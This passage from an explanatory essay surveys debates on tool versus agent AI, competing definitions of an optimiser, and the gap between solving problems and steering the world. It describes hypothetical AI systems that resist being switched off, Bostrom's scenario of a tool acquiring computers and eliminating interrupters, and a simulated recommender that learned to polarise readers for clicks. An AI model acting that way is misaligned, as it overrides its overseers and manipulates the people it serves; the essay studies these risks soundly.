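This defence of route planners is correct. To produce the cheapest-cure answer, a program needs a world model that includes the patient, a free choice of what to tell him, and a rule that scores messages by their consequences. A route planner has none of these, and its display routine only draws a line along the chosen roads. A linear-program solver and a chess engine that returns a move lack them too. Yudkowsky's argument about explanations gives no reason to distrust any of these programs, and he said that Google Maps was nowhere near as complex as a human brain.

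But Karnofsky wanted to draw a conclusion about systems that can plan anything. Such a system has to model people, since the success of most plans depends on how people react. Tallinn made this point in 2011, arguing that Karnofsky's program was either a narrow system, safe only because it was well below human level at something crucial, such as predicting people, or a general question-answering machine that seemed safe because the two of them had pictured it working on a narrow problem. Karnofsky replied that he did not think of the program as necessarily narrow.

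Google Maps is harmless because it displays its answers instead of acting on them, and because it models little besides roads and traffic. Karnofsky credits the first reason, but his example cannot show that displaying answers would make a system harmless if it modelled more of the world.

Some existing systems fall in between. A web search engine that learns from its users' clicks tends to rank pages higher if people are likely to click them. It may contain nothing anyone would call a model of a person, yet users' past reactions to its output influence what it shows next.

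### Much software acts without asking

Karnofsky told Tallinn that "pretty much all software to date" works with people by offering them predictions and suggestions. He took this as a reason to expect AGI to work that way too. Yudkowsky replied with counterexamples. A computer reallocates its memory without a person's approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix and corrects a skid. Factory robots weld without first sending suggestions to a human welder, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds.

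Yudkowsky suggests that people notice the software that talks to them and overlook the rest. In his view, designers ask for human advice only when it is worth the trouble and the delay, and usually it isn't. A driver could not read a suggestion about a skid in time to use it. Some theorem-proving software even reverses Karnofsky's arrangement, with a person proposing a route to the proof and the machine following it.

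These examples refute Karnofsky's generalisation, but most of them are not agents by his definition. A typical welding robot repeats programmed movements, and a computer can allocate memory by simple rules. Like the thermostat, they act without searching for the best action. The trading program comes closest to meeting his definition, if it chooses trades for their expected profit and then places them. So the examples show that software often acts unsupervised, but not that it often makes plans and carries them out.

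### Adding one line of code

Karnofsky's own contrast implies that a tool can become an agent very easily. If the two versions share step 1, a programmer only has to replace "report the best action" with "carry out the best action". A participant in the discussion of "tool" and "agent" makes the same point by saying that "What's the quickest route to get to my house?" calls for a tool and "Take me to my house" calls for an agent.

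Tallinn thought any powerful tool was unstable because somebody could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best data to send over the internet in pursuit of some goal, and then sent the data. His deliberately horrible example of a goal was removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such an extension was probably easy, but he wasn't certain, because a program that can only send data might achieve less than a rich and able-bodied person. He was more afraid of people who would use the tool to get whatever they wanted.

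The work needed to turn a tool into an agent depends on the task. A chess engine needs about one line of code, because the website only has to pass the move to the board. A car needs cameras, software to recognise pedestrians, and a lot of testing. Driverless taxis nonetheless carry paying passengers in several cities, so companies have found this work worthwhile, although it didn't seem tempting to Karnofsky in 2011.

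Given the same map and destination, an A* route search expands the same places in the same order whether its output goes to a screen or to a steering system. If execution is what makes a system an agent, then the taxi is an agent and the phone app is not, and the difference lies entirely outside the planner. This fits Franklin and Graesser's definition, which also depends on how a program is connected to its surroundings. But readers could not then infer how a system arrives at its plans from the fact that it is called an agent.

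### Advice that changes the traffic

A planner can also have large effects without executing anything. Suppose 600 drivers want to cross a town at the same time. The main road takes 30 minutes however many people use it. The side road takes 15 + n/20 minutes, where n is the number of drivers on it. When the side road is empty it takes 15 minutes, so an app that uses only current conditions recommends it to everyone. If all 600 follow the advice, the journey takes 15 + 600/20 = 45 minutes, which is 15 minutes longer than on the main road. If the app then detects the jam and sends the next 600 drivers to the main road, the side road empties and the cycle can begin again.

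The designers could fix this by making the app predict how drivers will respond to its advice. Sending 300 drivers down each road gives everyone a 30-minute journey, which is no better than leaving the side road empty. The average is lowest, at about 28 minutes, when the app sends only 150 drivers down the side road. Those drivers take 22.5 minutes and the other 450 take 30. To get this average, the app has to direct 450 people to the slower road while a faster one is available.

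This improved app meets Karnofsky's description of a tool. It displays a route, and each driver decides whether to follow it. But it also has a model of how its users behave, and it chooses what to tell them based on the effect on the whole town. If nearly everyone follows its suggestions, the drivers carry out its plan about as reliably as motors would. The app that looks only at current conditions also changes the traffic, but its search doesn't account for that.

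### What a person's approval adds

Oversight depends heavily on who carries out a plan. A driver who knows that a street market has closed a road can reject a suggested route that uses it before setting off. Yudkowsky did not deny that having people carry out plans has some value, but he admitted that he had not made much progress in describing precisely what it achieves.

Approval is worth most when the person can judge the plan and has time to do so. A driver can judge a route at a glance. A chess player who cannot follow Deep Blue's reasoning can only decide whether to trust the pawn move. Yudkowsky gives the example of a DNA sequence that supposedly makes a cancer-curing protein, when nobody can check without help that the protein would fold as predicted. The 600 drivers can each judge their own route, but none sees the advice the others received, so their separate approvals do not add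 up to approval of the overall plan.

Karnofsky expected people to let a tool collect data with less and less supervision, removing each review step once it proved unnecessary. This is a reasonable way to build trust in a program, but it can gradually make a tool into an agent, even if no one changes its search algorithm. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, argues that there is strong pressure to turn tools into agents. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes building advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single agent.

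A person's power to decline a plan does not show what kind of process made it. The two traffic apps would look alike on a phone, with the same map, coloured line and button to decline. To tell them apart, a driver would have to find out whether the app had looked for the fastest road or had worked out what 600 people would do when they read its advice.

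## What makes something an optimiser?

Definitions of "optimiser" differ on whether one has to look inside a system, as with the two traffic apps, to tell whether it is one. One definition is based on how unlikely a system's results are, which an observer can judge from outside. Another requires the system to contain a search guided by a score. A third requires a physical system to keep heading for the same end state when somebody interferes with it. A chess engine meets all three definitions, with some qualifications, but a tree doesn't meet all of them.

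### Measuring the result

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how small a target a system has hit. The calculation needs a set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from worst to best:

optimisation power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ number of all outcomes)

Optimisation power can be measured in bits, with each extra bit halving the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose there are 1,024 routes across a city and a random choice is equally likely to pick any of them. If a planner returns the fastest, only one route in 1,024 is at least as good, so its optimisation power is 10 bits. Returning the eighth-fastest route would give 7 bits, and returning one in the middle would give only 1. If some outcomes are more likely than others, one adds up the probabilities of those at least as good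 as the one achieved, instead of counting them.

The formula doesn't depend on how the system found the route, so it applies equally to a person, a program or natural selection. But the result depends heavily on which outcomes we count, even when the solver goes through the same steps. In the bakery example, the flour and the oven allow 1,816 different mixes of whole loaves and cakes. The solver's answer, 30 loaves and 40 cakes, is the best of them, so its optimisation power is 10.8 bits. If only the four corners of the region count as possible outcomes, it is 2 bits. If fractions of a cake count too, the best mix is a single point in a continuous region, so its share of the possibilities is zero and the solver's optimisation power is infinite.

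Stuart Armstrong, who examined the measure in 2012, gives the example of a machine that prints a whole number, prefers small ones and always prints 0. The machine scores about 33 bits if its printer can print up to ten digits, and about 66 bits if it can print up to twenty.

Armstrong also objects that a ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. If eight equally likely outcomes are worth 0 to 7, reaching the outcome worth 7 takes 3 bits, 6 takes 2 bits and 4 takes 1 bit. A system with an even chance of reaching 7 or 4 averages 2 bits, the same as one that is certain to reach 6. If the top outcome were worth ten trillion instead of 7, the gamble would be far better than a certain 6, but both systems would still average 2 bits because the ranking would be the same.

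*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by defining an optimiser in terms of expected scores. Every state of the world starts with a probability, and an optimiser is something that shifts probability towards high-scoring states. With no optimising power, the probabilities don't change. More power never lowers the expected score, and as power increases without limit, the expected score approaches the highest score of any state. The definition still requires someone to choose the initial probabilities.

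The choice of probabilities is the hardest part to justify. Yudkowsky says that they should describe what would happen without any optimisation. Armstrong replies that a final state of the world includes the fact that the system was there, so it isn't clear which states without the system correspond to which states with it. In chess, we could compare an engine's move with a random legal move or with a beginner's move. Suppose there are 32 legal moves and the best is to recapture a queen. The engine has achieved 5 bits of optimisation compared with a random choice, but almost none compared with a beginner, who would also have recaptured the queen. Yudkowsky notices that people judging machines similarly give no credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, however hard a chimpanzee would find it.

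The formula has no term for effort either. One critic complained that it leaves out the number of attempts a system needs. A participant in the discussion *How to measure optimisation power* answered that computing time and memory already count implicitly. That is true if the system has a deadline, since calculating for too long will make it achieve less. But two route planners that return the same route before the deadline get the same number of bits, even if one examined a thousand times as many roads. Armstrong accepts that the measure is about power in practice, so a foolish king has more of it than a brilliant peasant. Yudkowsky distinguishes it from intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so a chess engine can have a great deal of optimisation power without being intelligent in his sense.

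### Bottle caps and livers

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan (2018) argues against a family of definitions that includes Yudkowsky's. Under these definitions, a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. Filan's counterexample, credited to Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. Without the cap, the water would probably evaporate or spill. The cap makes the water far more likely to stay in, so the definitions would count it as an optimiser. Yet the cap is only a rigid object, and the person who designed it for this purpose did the optimising.

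Filan concedes that the bottle cap does not refute Yudkowsky, who also requires that there be no better description of the thing that avoids the idea of optimisation. If a coin always lands heads, it adds nothing to say that the coin "wants" to land heads, and "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a good description of a bottle cap. Yudkowsky thinks that talk of optimisation is useful when people cannot predict a system's intermediate steps but can predict a narrow final outcome. For example, spectators watching Stockfish play a beginner cannot predict its moves, but they can predict that it will win.

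This condition is problematic because it depends on the observer. Anyone with Stockfish's source code and enough time could work out every move without needing to mention optimisation. Yudkowsky accepts this dependence, and says that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of human beings as pursuing anything. Filan rejects it because he wants programmers to be able to tell from the code whether a program optimises, ideally before they run it.

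Filan's other counterexample is his own liver, which is too complicated to rule out as an optimiser by describing it simply. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. If results were the test, the liver would be optimising his bank balance, which is absurd. A reader suggested a weaker claim, that the liver and the bottle cap are both "downstream" of an optimiser. Filan answered that, by the same reasoning, the Earth's crust would be downstream of an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns.

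Definitions of this kind can also miss a real optimiser. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well, thinking ahead and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. Without his knowledge, the champion Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if Filan vanishes or starts to play badly. Filan's side would be more likely to win without him, so a definition that compares the outcome with what would happen in his absence would not count him as optimising for a win.

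One reader replied that if Filan cared only about his side winning, his failure to hand over to Shin would be a shortcoming. That may be true, but it concerns how well he pursues his goal, and Filan was asking whether he is pursuing it at all.

### Looking for a search inside

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the bottle cap to argue for a definition based on internal structure. Under this definition, an optimiser searches internally through possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar for those that score high on an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system". A* meets both requirements because it searches through paths and compares them by adding up stored distances. A thermostat stores a target temperature but doesn't search through options, so it is not an optimiser in this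 sense.

Under this definition, a system that was optimised for a purpose need not be an optimiser itself. A designer optimised the cap to keep water in, and a training process optimises an image-recognition network to make few errors, but neither the cap nor, in general, the network optimises anything. Hubinger and colleagues say much the same of plants, which follow rules that evolution has selected. Human brains also evolved, but they search for ways to reach goals of their own. A trained network could in principle do this too, and Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a "mesa-optimiser". Whether training produces such networks is an empirical question.

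Hubinger and colleagues have good reason not to rely on behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some objective function. For example, we can write an objective function for a brick that equals 1 if the brick does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. The brick always scores 1, but we learn nothing about it from this.

A table listing the move Stockfish would play in every chess position would be too large to build, but it would play exactly as Stockfish does. The structural definition counts Stockfish as an optimiser and the table as something that Stockfish's search has optimised. This distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to change the rules of chess, though not to an opponent. A programmer can give Stockfish the new rules and let it search again, though its evaluation may be poor at first, while the table would still list only moves chosen under the old rules.

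*Optimisation*, an essay on selection and prediction, generalises this point. Systems that predict how to reach an outcome tend to keep reaching it in new circumstances, while the products of selection do so less reliably and "needn't intend" the outcome. A program that searches the game tree in Connect Four relies on prediction, and flowers that evolved alongside their pollinators are products of selection. The essay treats AlphaZero's training as a mixture of the two.

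Search is harder to define exactly. Hubinger and colleagues include the algorithms that train neural networks, because these algorithms move through a space of possible parameters and improve the score. A commenter on *Optimisation* objects that gradient descent, the usual training method, has no pool of candidates to accept or reject, and just takes a small step in whichever direction improves the score fastest. Another commenter answers that gradient descent can be seen as choosing among all the small steps it could take. If this is enough for a search, a great many processes will qualify.

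Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately concerned with systems that push consistently towards an unsafe objective, and they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. In a later review of his own essay, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed a definition that would let people tell from a system's mechanism whether it was an optimiser.

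### Systems that recover from disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. The system includes both whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on, so the definition doesn't require identifying which object is the optimiser.

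His first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly moves x in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². If each step is 0.05 times the slope, the rule is:

new x = x − 0.2x(x² − 2)

The guesses start at 1, go to 1.2, 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41, and settle at 1.4142. If somebody overwrites the guess with 1.7 while the program is running, the next two guesses are 1.40 and 1.41, and the final answer is the same. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

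Not quite every number works as a starting point, although Flint says any will do. The program goes to −1.4142 if it starts at −1, and it never moves if it starts at 0, because the slope there is zero. If it starts at a very large number, its guesses get further and further away. These exceptions fit his definition well enough, because he holds that every basin of attraction has an edge.

He applies the definition to a series of physical cases:

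| System | Optimising system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, but a weak one | It rolls to the bottom from any point in the valley, but a barrier would stop it |
| Ball in a valley, with a robot that wants it at the bottom | Yes, a stronger one | The robot can lift the ball over the barrier |
| Builders, materials and a blueprint | Yes | If somebody removes a wall at night, the builders replace it |
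| Tree in fertile soil | Yes | It regrows lost branches, and can grow again from the stump |
| Moving billiard balls | No | Moving one ball changes where the balls come to rest |
| Satellite in orbit | No | After a push, it stays in its new orbit |
| Capped bottle of water | No | Water outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in |

The bottle cap does not count as an optimiser because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin. Flint describes the liver as a necessary part of an optimising system made up of a person trying to earn money and the economy around them. He does not say whether the liver itself is the optimiser, and compares that question to asking whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting".

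Flint describes three ways in which optimising systems differ. Robustness is the range of disturbances that a system can absorb. Duality is how far the part that optimises can be separated from the part it acts on. The two parts are easy to separate for a robot moving a vase and impossible to separate for a tree. Retargetability, or redirectability, is whether a tiny physical change would give the system a different target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells in the robot would make it take the vase somewhere else. No such change would make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. A tree falls in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would require editing the DNA in all of its cells at once.

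Flint suggests that retargetability may point towards something like an agent. It distinguishes a robot from a ball, but a thermostat is also highly retargetable. A thermostat connected to a heater brings a room back to 20 degrees after somebody opens a window, and changing one stored number makes it bring the room to 18 instead. So retargetability alone cannot distinguish the systems that most people would call agents.

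A reply in the forum discussion *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* uses Flint's idea to compare AI systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays towards a win from whatever position it is in. A language model with only its initial training does completely different things when its prompt changes. On this view, the language model is less like an optimiser than AlphaGo is, however clever its output, but the difference is one of degree.

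### A solver, a bottle cap, a tree and a chess engine

| System | By result | By internal structure | By dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-program solver | Yes, with any number of bits from 2 to infinity for the bakery | Yes | Yes, but only inside the computer |
| Bottle cap | Yes, unless a simpler description rules it out | No | No |
| Tree | Yes, if large, healthy trees rank high | No | Yes |
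| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Yes, against weaker opponents |

The tree causes the clearest disagreement. Very few arrangements of its atoms form a full-grown tree, so its optimisation power is enormous, and it recovers from injuries that would destroy any robot. But it doesn't compare possible branches and choose the best. Flint argues that natural selection, which might be said to have done the searching, explains where the seed came from but is not part of the patch of ground where the tree grows.

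The solver counts as an optimising system much as the square-root program does. If somebody replaced its current corner with another that the limits allow, the simplex method would still reach 30 loaves and 40 cakes. But if the baker misreads the answer and makes 30 cakes, the solver does nothing to correct the mistake. Its target is a state of the computer's memory, not of the bakery, which is one reason some writers want separate words for solving a problem and for steering the world.

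How well the chess engine fits Flint's definition depends on its opponent. Against a beginner, the engine will win from a wide range of positions. Moving a piece between turns will rarely change this, because the engine starts a new search each turn. Against an equally strong engine, most games are draws, so the game no longer tends reliably towards a win. The program is the same in both cases, so its status under Hubinger and colleagues' definition would not change, whereas Flint's definition applies to the engine, the board and the opponent together.

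These disagreements persist partly because the definitions serve different purposes. A measure of results helps in judging how much a system has achieved, while a definition based on structure is more useful for predicting what it will do in untested situations. *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, states that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it".

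### Optimising without reasons

None of the three definitions mentions acting for reasons. An agent, as most people use the word, does one thing rather than another because of what it wants or believes. Dovetail treats agents as a special kind of optimisation process and says that, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, they are "trying" to bring about changes. Flint deliberately leaves open whether optimisation requires intention. He suspects that people look for a central mind in a tree because they believe they have one themselves.

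A review published with Flint's essay argues that his definition leaves out learning. According to the reviewer, an agent can steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this requirement, the risks from optimising systems would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions. The reviewer also points out that Flint's example of an optimising system that is not an agent is a tree, and asks for an AI example.

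The square-root program is a fair candidate. It is software, it recovers from interference, and it learns nothing about its surroundings. It is debatable whether to call it AI, but the same is true of the linear-program solver.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition comes closest to including reasons, since a system that searches returns one option rather than another because of its score. Whether that counts as having a reason is part of the dispute about chess engines and winning. But the definition does not require the system to act on what it finds or to represent any purpose for its answer. The bakery's solver meets the definition, and it would return 30 loaves and 40 cakes even if the bakery had closed.

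## Is solving an optimisation problem the same as optimising the world?

In *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019), Joar Skalse argues that solving a problem and steering the world are quite different abilities, although people use the word "optimizer" for both. Skalse also argues that some arguments about the dangers of AI move from one to the other without justification.

### Solvers and environment optimisers

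A solver, which Skalse calls an "optimizer_1", takes a stated problem and runs an algorithm to find the best answer. Examples include linear-program solvers and SAT solvers, which look for a way to assign true or false to each statement in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. An environment optimiser, his "optimizer_2", reliably pushes its surroundings towards certain states. People do this, and so do programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring rewards.

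He claims that a system can be either of these without being the other. Suppose somebody connects the bakery's solver to a robot, so that an answer of 30 loaves and 40 cakes makes the robot roll forward 30 centimetres and turn 40 degrees. The solver still finds the best answer to its problem, but there is no reason to expect the robot to end up anywhere in particular unless somebody chose the connection cleverly.

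Skalse's opposite example is a simple reinforcement learner that keeps what it has learned in a table. Imagine a robot in a corridor of four squares, with a charger on square 4. It can move left or right, and it gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the charger. The table has an entry for each move from each square, and every entry starts at 0. After each move, the robot replaces the entry for that move with:

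reward + 0.9 × highest entry for the square it has reached

The charger's square counts as 0 because the run ends there. The first time the robot moves right from square 3, that entry becomes 1. The next time it moves right from square 2, that entry becomes 0.9, and the numbers gradually spread back along the corridor until they settle:

| Square | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
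| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 |

The robot always makes the move with the higher entry, so it reaches the charger from any square. If somebody carries it back to square 1, it sets off again. It has no map and chooses each move using only the current row of its table.

Once the robot has learned, a programmer could replace the whole table with the instruction "move right". The robot would behave in exactly the same way, but its program would contain nothing resembling an optimisation algorithm. This is true even if picking the larger of two numbers counts as a tiny search and the learning counts as a kind of optimisation.

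### A solver that resists being switched off

Skalse considers the objection that there is no sharp boundary between the inside and outside of a computer. Without that boundary, a solver might simply be an environment optimiser whose target is a state of its own machine.

He compares two programs. One solves very large linear programs very quickly. The other solves linear programs and also tries to prevent people from turning it off while it is working. Only the second is optimising the state of its computer. The first might still be the better solver, so the difference between them isn't power.

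To resist shutdown, a program needs a way to detect that someone is about to switch it off and an action that would stop them. The simplex method has neither. It only moves between corners of the region defined by the problem's constraints, so locking the server room door is not among its options. Running it on a computer a thousand times as fast would find the best corner sooner, but would not add either of these.

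### Bostrom's passage on tool software

Skalse mainly argues against a passage in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, about software that people intend to use only as a tool. Bostrom supposes that the software's search methods are sophisticated enough to manage the search itself. The software might start by planning where to look first, what data to gather and how to use the available computing power. It might then find an unorthodox plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it.

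Bostrom's passage starts with a powerful solver and ends with a system that optimises its environment. Skalse says that Bostrom doesn't explain how one becomes the other. A program can be extremely good at organising its own calculations without choosing its output for the effect it will have on its surroundings.

Existing solvers are limited evidence for his view. The simplex method needs a rule for choosing which neighbouring corner to move to, and a chess engine has to decide how long to spend on each move. Programmers have worked on both problems for decades, but the improved rules still only select a corner or an amount of thinking time.

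A commenter on the essay gave a better version of Bostrom's argument. Suppose a program searches through other programs, predicts which would produce an answer soonest, and runs that one. One candidate might make the computer's circuits emit radio waves, use them to reach a nearby router, break into a bank account and order faster hardware. If this were the quickest way to get the answer, the search would select it, even though the program had only been asked for an answer.

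Skalse replied that, depending on the design, an optimisation algorithm inside a superintelligent system might not be superintelligent itself or have access to what the rest of the system knows about the world. The commenter accepted that one design change would remove this particular leak. The search could score each program by a fixed estimate of its speed, such as the number of steps it takes, rather than by how soon the answer would actually arrive. Buying faster hardware would then not improve a program's score, because it doesn't reduce the number of steps.

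So the argument can work only if the search includes programs able to act on the outside world, can predict what they would do there, and scores them by the result. Bostrom's passage relies on the search being sophisticated, but sophistication alone doesn't provide any of these features.

### Every computer is a physical object

Another commenter argued that every solver is already an environment optimiser, because an algorithm is an abstraction and the real thing is a machine that rearranges matter until its memory holds the answer. On this view, preventing the machine from affecting anything outside itself is an engineering problem that engineers can fail to solve.

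Skalse accepted that one can view a solver this way, but thought it was often misleading. He wanted people to examine how far the distinction fails in each case, while the commenter insisted that it always fails to some extent.

A third participant gave the better answer that an environment optimiser systematically brings about a certain state of its surroundings, while any computer changes them in some way. A laptop solving the bakery's problem warms the room slightly, but it doesn't work towards any temperature. The participant added that the source of the feedback matters. A program that shortens a salesman's route by making small changes to it compares distances in its own memory, so its search can favour only states of that memory.

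A more careful version of the physical argument concerns a program that learns by filling in hidden parts of a fixed set of data. If it learned enough about the world to infer that it was running on a computer, it might also infer that its own operations could alter the data, perhaps by sending out radio signals. It might then choose predictions for their effects. The commenter who proposed this was "not super-confident" about it. The argument also requires a program that can model itself, which ordinary SAT and linear-program solvers cannot do.

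The physical argument shows that solvers have side effects, but not that they select those effects. If having side effects were enough, a pocket calculator would also be an environment optimiser.

### Training can change what a program does

A solver will not normally rewrite itself, but a training process can change it. One commenter expected that training would often produce a solver first and an environment optimiser later. Skalse agreed. He told another commenter that he had not really argued for or against this possibility, and only wanted people to notice when an argument depended on it.

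*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes how this could happen even if nobody changes the task. It considers a program that recommends content and is scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The program is meant to improve by making better predictions, but its score also rises if it ends up with users who are easier to predict. Whether it learns to raise its score this way might depend on how it is trained. The paper found that high levels of this failure could result from population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and replaces the worst with variants of the best. A copy can score higher than the others because of how it has changed its users.

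This is a good reason not to call a trained program a solver just because its task sounds like a calculation. But it doesn't undermine the distinction, since a program can only change from one kind into the other if there are two kinds. It also doesn't apply to the simplex method, which isn't trained and doesn't change as it solves more problems.

### Solving a model of the world

One commenter proposed that the difference is whether a system has knowledge of its environment. If someone encoded how the world works as a logical formula and used an extremely powerful SAT solver to find actions that would achieve a goal, the solver would look like an environment optimiser.

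In the corridor, one statement could be "the robot is on square 2 at time 1" and another "the robot moves right at time 1". The formula would encode how each move changes the robot's position. If the robot is on square 1 at time 1 and has to be on square 4 at time 4, the solver returns "right, right, right". The same software could look for a fault in a circuit if given a different formula, so it is a planner here only because of what the formula describes.

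A commenter asked whether a solver that found plans for the world but didn't carry them out would count as an environment optimiser. The commenter thought it was more like a solver, and that one which also carried out its plans would be both a solver and an environment optimiser. This is Karnofsky's criterion again, and it has the same difficulty, which is that a person may carry out a plan without understanding it.

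Another reader argued that the most useful solvers would all be environment optimisers. A program that looks for a cure for cancer should avoid cures that are agonising, unaffordable or damaging to the patient's mind, so it needs to know a lot about people. If its model of the world is good enough, the model will include the program itself and show that nobody will be cured if people turn the program off before it finishes. Skalse found it quite plausible that a system which produces plans for achieving something in the world would behave like an environment optimiser. He said this was compatible with his point, which was to keep the concepts apart. He was less sure that such a program would take its own existence into account, and suggested that it might be easier to build one that didn't.

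This reply limits the distinction more than the other two do. "Solver" describes an algorithm, and the algorithm alone does not determine what its answers are about. Nobody can write down a formula for the whole world, and no SAT solver could solve one, but a general planner would need only a rough model of it.

### Selection and control

The two ways of getting the robot to its charger also give different results after an accident. Suppose somebody picks the robot up after its first step and puts it back on square 1. If it is following the SAT solver's plan, it makes its two remaining moves and stops on square 3, short of the charger, whereas with the table it still reaches the charger.

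*Selection vs Control* (Abram Demski, 2019) divides optimisation along similar lines. A selection process tries a candidate, finds out how good it is, and tries another. Bad candidates waste only time, because only the final output counts. Demski's main example of a control process is a heat-seeking missile. It flies only once, so it can't go back and try another path, and each turn affects which turns are possible later.

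Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power depends on which outcomes count as possible. When a SAT solver plans three moves, each left or right, the problem itself fixes the possibilities at eight plans. A missile makes only one flight, so to apply the measure, someone has to imagine the other flights it could have made.

In a comment on Skalse's essay, Demski wrote that he thought they were making the same distinction, though his version was broader and less exact. They agree about linear-program solvers, but natural selection is harder to classify. Demski counts it as selection because it tries out many organisms and keeps the ones that survive, but it works on living populations rather than on candidates in a computer's memory, and it changes the world in the process.

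He lists five examples on the way from inert objects to agents:

| Example | How it works |
|---|---|
| Bottle cap | It has no meaningful sensors or actuators |
| Thermostat | It senses a temperature and corrects any difference from the target |
| Plant | It resembles a very complicated thermostat, but has no apparent stored target |
| Guided missile | It tracks its target with a simple world model, and probably steers by formulas rather than search |
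| Chess program | It searches through a great many moves before it makes one |

Only the chess program meets Hubinger and colleagues' structural definition of an optimiser. Demski thinks things become "agent-like" somewhere earlier in the series, and he calls plants relatively agentic. He does not say where the change occurs or offer a test for it, so this is an intuition about the examples.

A chess program is a controller when it plays an opponent, since it cannot take a move back. It chooses each move by running a selection process on positions that exist only in its memory. Demski says that putting this kind of search inside a controller is the best known way to make it very powerful. The controller can make mistakes in the search without acting on them, but the search's answer is only as good as its model. A route planner with an old map may find the shortest route on that map and still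 send a driver to a bridge that no longer exists.

Selection and control can contain each other in other ways too. Engineers may train a robot's control network by trying out many versions of it in a simulator. A good search also has to include control over which candidates get time, because time spent on a bad candidate can't be recovered. AlphaZero does this with a formula for choosing the next simulation.

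Demski complains that computer scientists often confuse the two. They design a method for control, test it in a simulator, then make "improvements" that help only if the program can start over. A driving program that learns by crashing a thousand times may do well in a simulator, but nobody could train it that way on a real road.

Demski tried several ways to make the distinction between selection and control exact and found problems with each. Perfect feedback does not separate the two, because chess engines search with imperfect scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Control also does not require earlier choices to affect later ones. Demski classes a gambler playing a row of slot machines as a case of control, even if the odds never change, because every pull costs money, including those made to learn the odds. He concludes that selection and control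 may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and says that he is still "somewhat confused".

### Rankings that change their readers

A company that tests a new ranking on its users has much the same problem as the gambler, because users see the poor results it tries. But users may change in response to what they read, whereas a slot machine's odds stay the same when someone plays it.

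A web search engine that scores pages only by how well they match a query is a solver. Recommenders, which choose videos, products or posts for people, also started out selecting largely for relevance. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), the big platforms have since all come to infer what people prefer mainly from their behaviour, including how long they look at something and whether they finish or share it.

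That behaviour depends partly on the ranking. *Performative Power* (2022) discusses figures showing that an advertisement in the second slot beside search results gets about 0.023 clicks per appearance, and that moving it to the first slot adds 0.0048, or about 21%. The clicks therefore reflect the layout of the page as well as interest in the product.

Learning from clicks does not in itself reward a system for changing its users' tastes. Suppose a reader clicks on 40% of gardening articles and 30% of political ones, and each political article the reader sees raises the click rate for politics by 10 percentage points, up to a limit of 70%. A program that maximises the chance of the next click always recommends gardening, and can expect 4 clicks from ten recommendations. Recommending politics every time would bring an expected 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 6 × 0.7 = 6 clicks. A program scored on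 total clicks over all ten recommendations therefore does better by changing the reader's tastes than by recommending what the reader already prefers.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal test for this, using a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. If a path leads from the program's decision through the reader's opinions to the program's reward, the program may have an incentive to influence those opinions. The diagram cannot show how strong the incentive is or whether a program would learn to act on it.

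In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a program would learn to do so. They simulated five readers, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and three sources of political articles: left, centre and right. The strongly left-wing reader, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. When a partisan reader saw an article from the opposing side, the simulation made them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

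Like the corridor robot, the recommender used Q-learning without a neural network. It made 30 recommendations to each reader and got a reward for every click. Its only input was a count of how many articles from each source it had recommended and how many the reader had clicked, with no information about the reader's opinions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each reader. With left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of each run on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. In the next quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although these readers rarely clicked on them. For the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the readers were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing readers, and gave the centrist reader the kind of articles they already liked. It followed the same pattern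 with readers that were not used in training.

This recommender is an environment optimiser but not much of a solver, and its environment is a simulated reader. It polarised its readers without planning ahead or representing what an opinion is.

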